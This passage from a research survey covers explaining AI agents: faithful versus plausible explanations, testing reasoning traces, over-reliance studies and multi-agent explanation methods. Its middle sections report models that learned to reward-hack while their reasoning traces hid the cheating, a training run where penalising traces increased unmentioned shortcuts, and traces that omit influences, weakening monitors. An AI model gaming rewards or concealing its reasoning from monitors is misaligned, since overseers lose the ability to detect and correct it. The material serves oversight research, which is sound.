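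The study compared Sidecar with no panel at all, so part of the benefit could have come from having a second assistant to talk to. Five participants said novelty affected how much they used Sidecar. Pu and colleagues counted how often people opened the suggestions and sent new instructions, but did not measure whether the finished videos and applications came closer to what people wanted.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

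Most of these studies measured whether people could detect or understand something. Participants named goals in Towers and colleagues' study, found causes in Singh and colleagues' study, and revised their estimates in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, but none of them had a chance to correct an agent. Sidecar's users did, but the evidence that they caught unwanted decisions comes from interviews.

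Correcting an agent can take different knowledge from spotting its mistake. In Kangaroo, another game that Delfosse and colleagues studied, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her baby. Agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earned more points. Anyone who watched could see the problem. To fix it, the researchers had to add a reward for getting closer to the baby and train new agents, which then completed the level. An ordinary user probably couldn't write a reward or train an agent. With a language-model agent, the user can at least type a new instruction, though this may correct the agent's behavior only on the current task.

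The coffee-robot study in which people guided a real arm measured the reward after their corrections, but the participants had already been told what mattered in the task. A fuller test would give people an agent with a wrong goal, show explanations to only some of them, and let everyone correct the agent. The researchers would then need to test the corrected agents in situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent in Pong.

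## Does an agent's explanation match what drives its behaviour?

An explanation can help a person correct an agent only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what drove the agent's behaviour. An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. For example, the Pong agent that ignored the ball tracked the opponent's paddle instead. If it explained its play by saying "I follow the ball", that would be plausible but unfaithful. Most players would find the faithful explanation, "I follow the other paddle", hard to believe.

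The same mismatch can appear in a language model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), which is the text the model writes while working on a problem, before its answer. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat for reward during training. When training penalised drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour, a model learned to cheat while its trace described a real attempt to solve the problem.

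### Correcting the wrong cause

The calendar assistant said it kept Friday afternoons free because the user had declined meetings then, and the user could correct it by replying that their course had ended. But suppose the assistant actually avoids Friday afternoons for everyone, because few of the calendars it learned from had meetings then. The reply would correct a belief that played no part in the decision, and the assistant would still keep Friday afternoons free.

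In that case the user will probably notice. It is worse if the assistant books one Friday meeting because the user has just mentioned Fridays, and then returns to its old habit. The user thinks they have fixed the problem and stops checking. The correction could also cause problems elsewhere, for example if the assistant starts to disregard meetings the user declined for good reasons. The explanation would also mislead any other agent that relied on it, such as a colleague's assistant.

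An agent can report its reward function truthfully and still mislead people about its behaviour. An accurate report of the Pong agent's reward would not have revealed that the agent was watching the wrong object. The self-driving car in the REVEALE method is less exposed to this problem because it works out its policy from the same reward function that it explains. Many agents instead learn their policy by trial and error, and may learn something that is not in the reward function.

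### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) divides explanation methods into two broad kinds. Some build a model whose workings people can read. Others, called post hoc methods, try to explain an existing model without changing it, often by varying its inputs and watching its outputs.

The decision tree for Pong is a built-in explanation if the tree itself chooses the moves. A person can then trace any move through its yes-or-no tests, and nothing else affects the choice. Researchers still need to check that the inputs match their labels, for example by comparing the position listed for "ball" with the ball's true position. They also need to know which system is playing. If the neural network that Delfosse and colleagues used to make the tree were still playing, the tree would only describe the network, and the two might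 sometimes choose different moves.

An after-the-fact explanation often takes the form of a second, simpler model that imitates the agent. The usual test of its fidelity is how often the two agree:

fidelity = situations in which the second model predicts the agent's action / all situations tested

A similar test of the policy graphs for Overcooked measured how often the agent went on to fulfil an intention that the graph attributed to it. Such tests measure prediction, but a second model can predict well for the wrong reasons. In ordinary games of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays so close to the height of the ball that a second model with the rule "move towards the ball" would agree with the agent almost all the time, even if the agent were following the paddle.

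Researchers have to intervene to tell the two causes apart, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent. The same test works for other explanations. If an explanation is accurate, removing a feature described as important should change the agent's behaviour, and removing one described as irrelevant should not.

Built-in explanations are easier to trust, but they require designing the agent around them. After-the-fact methods work on existing agents, including those too large for anyone to inspect directly. A language model's reasoning trace shares features with both. The model writes the trace before the answer, and the answer may depend on it, but the trace may leave out factors that affected the answer.

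### Testing a reasoning trace

Researchers usually test traces by planting an influence and seeing whether the model reports it. *Lie to Me* (2026) sets out the procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. **Plain run.** The model answers a question, and the researchers record its answer and trace.
2. **Hinted run.** The model answers the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C.
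3. **Influence.** The researchers count the hint as an influence only if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. **Acknowledgement.** For those cases alone, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of influenced cases in which it does. Some models might have switched to C by chance, so *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, and adds hints that always point to a wrong answer. The model is unlikely to give that same wrong answer without the hint.

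The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Under the rules in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a trace passes if it attributes the answer to the expert. A remark that "the answer is supposed to be C" is ambiguous, because it defers to a source without naming it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes mentioning a user's preference from recording a decision to act on it.

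Results also depend on whether researchers check the model's reasoning trace or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The trace mentioned the hint in 87.9 per cent of them, but the answer shown to the user did so in only 32.9 per cent. In more than half of all cases, therefore, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The count for traces relied on keywords, so it may include some that mentioned the hint without saying that it affected the answer.

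A separate question is whether the answer depends on the trace at all. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting text into traces and found a clear effect. Two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 originally included an expected item in more than 99 per cent of their responses. With a hint against the item in the trace, the Qwen models included it less than 15 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 between 26 and 44 per cent, depending on the hint. Researchers can also delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, although *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that the edited trace may be unlike anything the model would have written.

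### An influence that the trace leaves out

A trace can affect the answer and still be incomplete. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that traces fail to report influences when the model could have answered without a trace, in which case the trace may only justify an answer the model has already reached. They argued that people can rely on the trace to reveal what they are looking for when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in medical diagnosis.

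They compared p₁, the probability that a model gives the right diagnosis when the prompt includes a fact about the patient, with p₀, the probability when it does not. If the fact helps, the share of right diagnoses that it influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. R is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the right diagnoses. If the influence is mentioned in only 2 per cent of the traces behind those diagnoses, the score is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1 out of a possible 1.

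To rule out reasoning traces that only justified a decision the model had already made, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time when it wrote no reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct responses in these cases, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never contained any mention of either influence.

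Bürger and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model may need the trace for one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single step that leaves no text. They expect traces to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence itself, but they have not tested this.

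A patient's sex can be good evidence for a diagnosis, so omitting it from the trace is not a sign of deceit. But the omission makes the model harder to correct. A doctor who thought the model gave sex too much weight would find nothing in the trace to object to, and changing the steps that do appear might not change the influence of sex on the diagnosis. The method estimates how often a fact mattered across many responses, so it cannot show whether the fact mattered in a particular one. The experiments used four fairly small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

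An incomplete trace can still help people catch misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the trace worked far better than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. A trace containing "I'll just make the tests pass" is enough to alert a supervisor, whatever else it omits. Someone trying to correct the agent needs more information because they have to find the cause.

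### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a trace less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same period, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

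As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words in the trace would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

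Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence is limited to a small run that was not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

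### When there is less reasoning to read

Traces may become less useful even if nobody penalises them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the initial training on general text, makes models better at solving problems without writing out the steps. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that, in pre-release tests of leading models, newer models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had expected.

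If a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, it composes any explanation for the user afterwards. That explanation may be right, but the user has no trace to compare it with. Researchers can still change the question and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how information relevant to the reasoning develops in those states and uses this to detect unfaithful traces. The paper recommends treating the results as a diagnostic tool rather than as the true explanation, so this method needs checking too.

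### Training on explanations or checking them

Developers can use explanations to train an agent or as evidence about what drives its behaviour. The Google case shows how training on explanations can make them less reliable as evidence. A model that loses reward for describing a shortcut can either stop taking the shortcut or stop describing it. Training does not distinguish between the two, because both improve the model's score.

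Aligning an agent through explanations can create the same pressure. If the calendar assistant learns from which explanations its user accepts, it can avoid complaints by scheduling better or by giving reasons the user likes. REVEALE's car is less able to do the second, because changing its explanation means changing the reward function it uses for planning. A language model that writes its explanations freely doesn't have this constraint.

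The main argument for keeping the uses apart is that if developers never reward or penalise the trace, training puts less pressure on the model to make it look good, and the trace remains a fairly independent source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the opportunity to monitor traces as fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it, though it does not go quite as far as arguing that the uses should be kept apart.

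However, keeping the uses apart doesn't guarantee faithful traces. Bürger and colleagues found that traces omitted influences even though the models hadn't been trained to hide them, and better pretraining reduces the need for written reasoning regardless of how developers use penalties. Small amounts of pressure may also be tolerable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that including a trace monitor in the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned when the optimisation was light. OpenAI later accidentally graded some models' reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

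The training reward also matters. Penalising a trace for mentioning a shortcut teaches the model which words to avoid. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which Sanneman and colleagues used to measure how much a simplified explanation reveals about a reward. The training involves no monitor, so the model cannot learn to evade one.

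Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. This is good evidence that training on explanations doesn't have to ruin them, but a trace can be informative about the output and still omit some of its causes. For example, a trace that ends with a diagnosis predicts that diagnosis very well, even if it omits the influence of the patient's sex.

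Training on reasons can also be sound if developers judge the result by something other than the reasons the model gives. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* are based on what the models did in tests, so they hold even if the models' stated reasons were unfaithful. But developers can no longer treat similar explanations from the trained model as independent evidence of its motives, because training has taught it to produce them. The AI clerk, for example, kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it.

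## When do explanations make people rely on an agent too much?

Even a faithful explanation can lead people to accept a bad decision. A person can accept or reject an agent's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

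Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure the problem as

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

Higher trust doesn't by itself improve a user's decisions, because it can lead them to accept more bad proposals as well as more good ones. Suppose the calendar assistant proposes ten meetings, of which six suit the user and four don't. Without explanations, the user accepts four of the good proposals and two of the bad ones, so six of their ten decisions are right. With explanations, they accept five good proposals and three bad ones. They accept eight proposals instead of six but still make six right decisions, and over-reliance, the share of bad proposals they accept, rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

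Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people answer separate questions with an AI system's advice, rather than work with an agent for weeks as members of a human-agent team might.

### More acceptance, but no more accuracy

Earlier studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In a nutrition task, for example, people were right 46 per cent of the time alone and 74 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood the advice.

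Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. About 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Everyone with the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was either highlighting of the most influential words in a review or, for the LSAT, a short argument written by a person.

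On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's choice tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to be wary. When Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' comments, only 5 per cent of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

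The study also tested an adaptive explanation, which argued for both of the top two answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

### What changed when researchers pooled the studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

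Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI when classifying birds. They scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI when detecting fake hotel reviews, which was below the AI's own 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

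Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an update on generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

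The result for explanations did change. In the newer studies, people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is some evidence that explanations can help, but not that they reduce over-reliance. The gain is measured against people working alone, so it could come from people accepting more advice from an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the analysis as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

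### A persuasion paradox that became less certain

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which a panel was missing from a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

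In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues measured the recovery rate, which is how often people rejected a wrong answer from the AI and found the right one. People who read a fluent explanation by a language model recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 per cent), while people who saw the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options recovered in 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent).

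An earlier version of the paper called this pattern a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations could increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. The revised version makes more cautious claims. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of AI support (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 18. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either.

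The comparison has other weaknesses. The answers with explanations came from one AI model and those with probabilities from another, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group, so the AI's errors may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other. A low recovery rate also doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance. Unaided participants solved only 24.6 per cent of these puzzles, so many people who rejected the AI's answer would have picked another wrong one. The probabilities may have helped simply by showing which option the AI ranked second.

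A third experiment, on LSAT questions, gave the opposite result:

| Support (20 people each) | Accepted right answers (per cent) | Recovered from wrong answers (per cent) | Overall accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

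People who read the language model's explanations did best on every measure, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so the strength of the evidence on recovery is unclear.

Both versions include the LSAT experiment, so mainly the interpretation changed. Cohen and colleagues now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. Their data fit this conclusion better than the claim of a general paradox, but groups of 20 are too small to show that the different kinds of support work equally well on the visual puzzles.

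### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that they help only in this way, and that in most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat reliance as a choice between doing the task alone, using the explanation to check the AI's answer, and just accepting the answer. Accepting takes the least effort, so people will often accept the answer if checking it is about as much work as doing the task. They are likely to check more when the explanation saves them a lot of work or when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

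The researchers tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that predicted which of four exits led out of a maze. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so these participants could catch the error by following it.

- **Harder mazes.** The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves.
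- **Harder explanations.** A written route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, and people who read one over-relied more than those who saw the highlighted route.
- **Obvious errors.** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher stakes.** People over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, perfect checking is worth 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

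The account also helps explain some of the earlier findings. Checking an argument about an LSAT question can take as much effort as answering it, and few of Bansal's participants tried. In Cohen's visual puzzles, people had to match a written explanation to a pattern of shapes, a task much like checking the written route through the maze.

But the mazes suit the theory unusually well, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give a wrong answer with an argument that has no obvious flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected highlighted routes to help on medium-sized mazes. The routes didn't help, and the researchers suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. Similarly, one could say that Cohen's LSAT explanations worked and Bansal's failed because only Cohen's made the answers easy to check. Unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort checking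 takes, the theory can fit almost any result.

Explanations might also help people who can't check the answer at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers questions that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong.

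| What people saw | Accepted right answers (per cent) | Accepted wrong answers (per cent) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

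The second column of figures is over-reliance as Vasconcelos and colleagues define it, and the last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. The two can move in opposite directions. A one-sided argument raised over-reliance slightly but lowered false trust, because people also accepted many more right answers. If a study reported only one of these figures, the same explanation could look harmful or helpful depending on which one it reported.

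Showing people arguments for and against an answer did best on both measures, which suggests that a reason to doubt an answer can help even when checking is difficult. But the evidence is weak, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance. The one-sided arguments were the most popular. People said 83 per cent of them helped explain how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards.

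Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. That fits the account in which reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, since a source gives people something to look up.

### How over-reliance keeps an agent's error alive

In all of these experiments, the AI didn't change in response to people's decisions. But an agent that learns from its user relies on the user's objections to correct its mistakes. If a persuasive explanation leads the user to accept a bad decision, the agent gets no correction and its misunderstanding persists.

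For the user whose over-reliance rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the chance of accepting three bad proposals in a row would rise from about 13 to 42 per cent if each decision were independent. The real figure could be higher, because a reason that satisfied them the first time will probably satisfy them again. The problem is worse if the assistant treats acceptance as approval, because it then counts each bad meeting they accept as evidence that they wanted it.

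People can become more careful after they catch an error. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants who had resisted a language model's attempts to deceive them complied much less afterwards. But a user who never notices the first error has no reason to become more careful. Users can also become too suspicious and reject meetings that suit them, and these false corrections may make the assistant unlearn something it had right.

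Explanations may work better for aligning an agent than for exam questions, because people can often check assumptions about their own wishes from memory. If the assistant says it kept Friday afternoon free because of a course, the user knows at once whether the course has ended. But if it says only that a free afternoon will help them concentrate, they may well agree and never learn that it still assumes they are taking the course. Showing users the choices an agent made without asking can help in the same way, if the wrong assumption is among the things shown.

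## How can the joint behaviour of several agents be explained?

A user can compare a single assistant's reasons for planning their week a certain way with what they wanted, but when several agents work together, the reason for one agent's action may lie in what another agent did. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) describe a drone and two ground robots on a rescue mission. The drone needs a ground robot's help to rescue a victim, and removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. If the drone just hovers beside the victim, it may be waiting for a ground robot that is busy elsewhere.

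Often no agent sees the whole situation. In a team of rescue robots, for example, each robot may observe only the squares around it and know nothing about the others' progress. Each robot can report the order of its own tasks, but without a shared clock it may be unclear whether one robot put out a fire before or after another reached the victim.

### Why separate explanations leave out cooperation

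The simplest approach is to explain each agent separately and show the results side by side. This can mislead people even if every explanation is accurate. Suppose that in every run, two of three robots lift a fallen beam and the third puts out a fire:

| Share of runs (per cent) | Robots lifting the beam | Robot putting out the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

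Robots 1 and 2 each lift the beam in 70 per cent of runs, and robot 3 does so in 60 per cent, so a separate chart for each robot would show lifting the beam as its most likely task. Someone reading the three charts would expect all three robots to be at the beam and none at the fire, which never happens.

Policy graphs revealed an idle cook in Overcooked, but they do not yet explain how agents interact. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) lists this as future work.

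### Agents under central control

The 2022 method of Boggess, Kraus and Feng is for agents that share a single policy, which chooses all their actions together based on every agent's situation. A program builds a graph from many runs, like the Overcooked graphs but for the whole team. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. It then finds the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission. A route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the program gives each step with probability p a length of −log p and finds the shortest route.

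In the rescue example, this turns 63 situations and 577 possible transitions into a chart with three columns. First the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and finally the drone puts out the fire.

The method also answers questions. An earlier technique for single agents, applied to the whole team, answered "When does the drone rescue the victim?" with conditions about whether a ground robot had detected the fire or the obstacle. These conditions were irrelevant, and the answer left out the help the drone needed. Boggess and her co-authors therefore tell the program which tasks require cooperation, so that it considers only the relevant robots and facts. The program then answers that the drone and at least one ground robot must both detect the victim. Considering fewer facts also makes the program faster. With 19 warehouse robots, it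 answered a "when" question in about four seconds, while the earlier technique had not finished after an hour.

In a study with 116 people, participants answered on average 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. They answered 5.2 out of 6 correctly with the improved answers and 2.3 with the earlier technique.

### Agents that act independently

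Many teams have no central controller. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend the approach to agents that each follow their own policy and see only their own surroundings. Their program starts from each agent's log of the tasks it completed. Here is an invented example with three agents and four tasks:

| Agent | First task | Second task |
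|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Clear the rubble | Put out the fire |
| Robot 2 | Clear the rubble | Rescue the victim |
| Drone | Rescue the victim | Check the stairs |

The program combines the logs into a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks came before which.

1. **Boxes.** It draws one box for each task and writes in the agents that completed it. The rubble box contains robots 1 and 2, and the victim box contains robot 2 and the drone. The method assumes that agents who share a task complete it at the same moment.
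2. **Arrows.** It draws an arrow from the start to each agent's first task, and from each task to the next one in the same agent's log.
3. **Tidying up.** It deletes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary. The drone's log produced an arrow from the start straight to the victim, but the path through the rubble already shows that the victim came after the start.

The finished diagram has two branches:

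- start → rubble → victim → stairs
- start → rubble → fire

The diagram contains information that no single agent had. The rubble doesn't appear in the drone's log, but because robot 2 took part in both the clearing and the rescue, the diagram shows that the drone checked the stairs after the other two agents had cleared the rubble. No path connects the fire to the victim, so robot 1 could have put the fire out before, during or after the rescue.

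To answer a question, the program compares diagrams from many simulated runs. For "when" questions, it looks for the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the points where the agents completed the task from the other points in the runs. If it cannot tell whether another task came first, it keeps that task as a possible condition and uses the word "may". If other runs followed the same pattern, the answers could look like this:

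| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robot 2 and the drone rescue the victim? | Robot 2 and the drone must both take part, and the team must have cleared the rubble. The team may also need to have put out the fire. |
| Why don't they rescue the victim when the team has only cleared the rubble? | The team may need to put out the fire. |
| What do the agents do after the rescue? | They check the stairs. They may also put out the fire. |

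These answers describe the order of events, which is only weak evidence that one event depends on another. If robot 2 always happens to clear the rubble first, the program can report that it must do so, even if the rubble never blocked the way to the victim. An answer that uses "may" is even weaker evidence, because the fire could be at the other end of the building. An operator who took the second answer as advice might send help to the fire while the victim waited.

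### How well the diagrams work

In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and which tasks had to come first. The program summarised the diagrams for them as a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, and showed the three most common plans. With these summaries, participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each agent, a statistically significant difference. They rated the new summaries as slightly more complete but did not significantly prefer them in any other way, perhaps because the separate graphs looked like familiar flow charts.

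In the second study, 21 people used the program's answers to predict what four robots would do in a mission with four tasks. They did significantly better on all three types of question than with answers that combined separate explanations of each robot. The average gain for each type was more than twice its standard deviation. Participants also rated the program's answers higher on all seven measures, including trust, and took no longer to respond.

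Part of this advantage came from the test's design. One question asked participants to select every task that could come next, and only the new answers included the tasks that "may" follow. The result shows that people can use information about uncertainty when they have it, but the comparison would have been fairer if both sets of answers had contained it. Both studies were also small and recruited mostly young adults through university mailing lists.

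The largest settings that Boggess and colleagues tested were much bigger than the ones that people had to understand. One, a warehouse, had 19 tasks and four agents, and two others had nine agents and seven or nine tasks. The program processed 100 runs of each in less than a second. In the warehouse, the average diagram had 20 boxes, while the separate graphs had 1,274 boxes in total.

That comparison makes the diagrams look better than they are, because each one covers a single run, while the graphs covered all 100. In one nine-agent rescue setting, every run produced a different diagram, so the three most common plans would have represented only three runs. In the warehouse, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. Few people would read all 153 "may" sentences and find the relevant one.

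### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Changing an earlier event and rerunning the situation can show whether that event mattered. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model does this by sending queries to a simulator. The queries can remove a vehicle, add one, change how one behaves from a chosen moment onward, or retrieve what one was doing.

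In one example, car 1 cuts in front of car 0 and slows down to turn right. Car 0 moves into the left lane, and a user asks why. AXIS might proceed as follows:

1. It removes car 1 and runs the simulation again. Car 0 now stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to car 1.
2. It puts car 1 back and makes car 0 stay in its lane. Car 0 has to slow down, so changing lanes saved time.
3. It asks what car 2 was doing. Car 2 was giving way, and the language model concludes that it had no influence.

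The language model can ask up to ten such questions before writing an explanation. With AXIS, GPT-4.1 correctly explained that car 0 was avoiding car 1. Without the simulator, it incorrectly explained that car 1 had moved ahead and created space.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human users. It compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict a car's goal and next action. Both predictions are among the tests that Gyevnar and Towers recommend.

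| Language model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, with AXIS | Goals predicted, alone (per cent) | Goals predicted, with AXIS (per cent) | Actions predicted, alone (per cent) | Actions predicted, with AXIS (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
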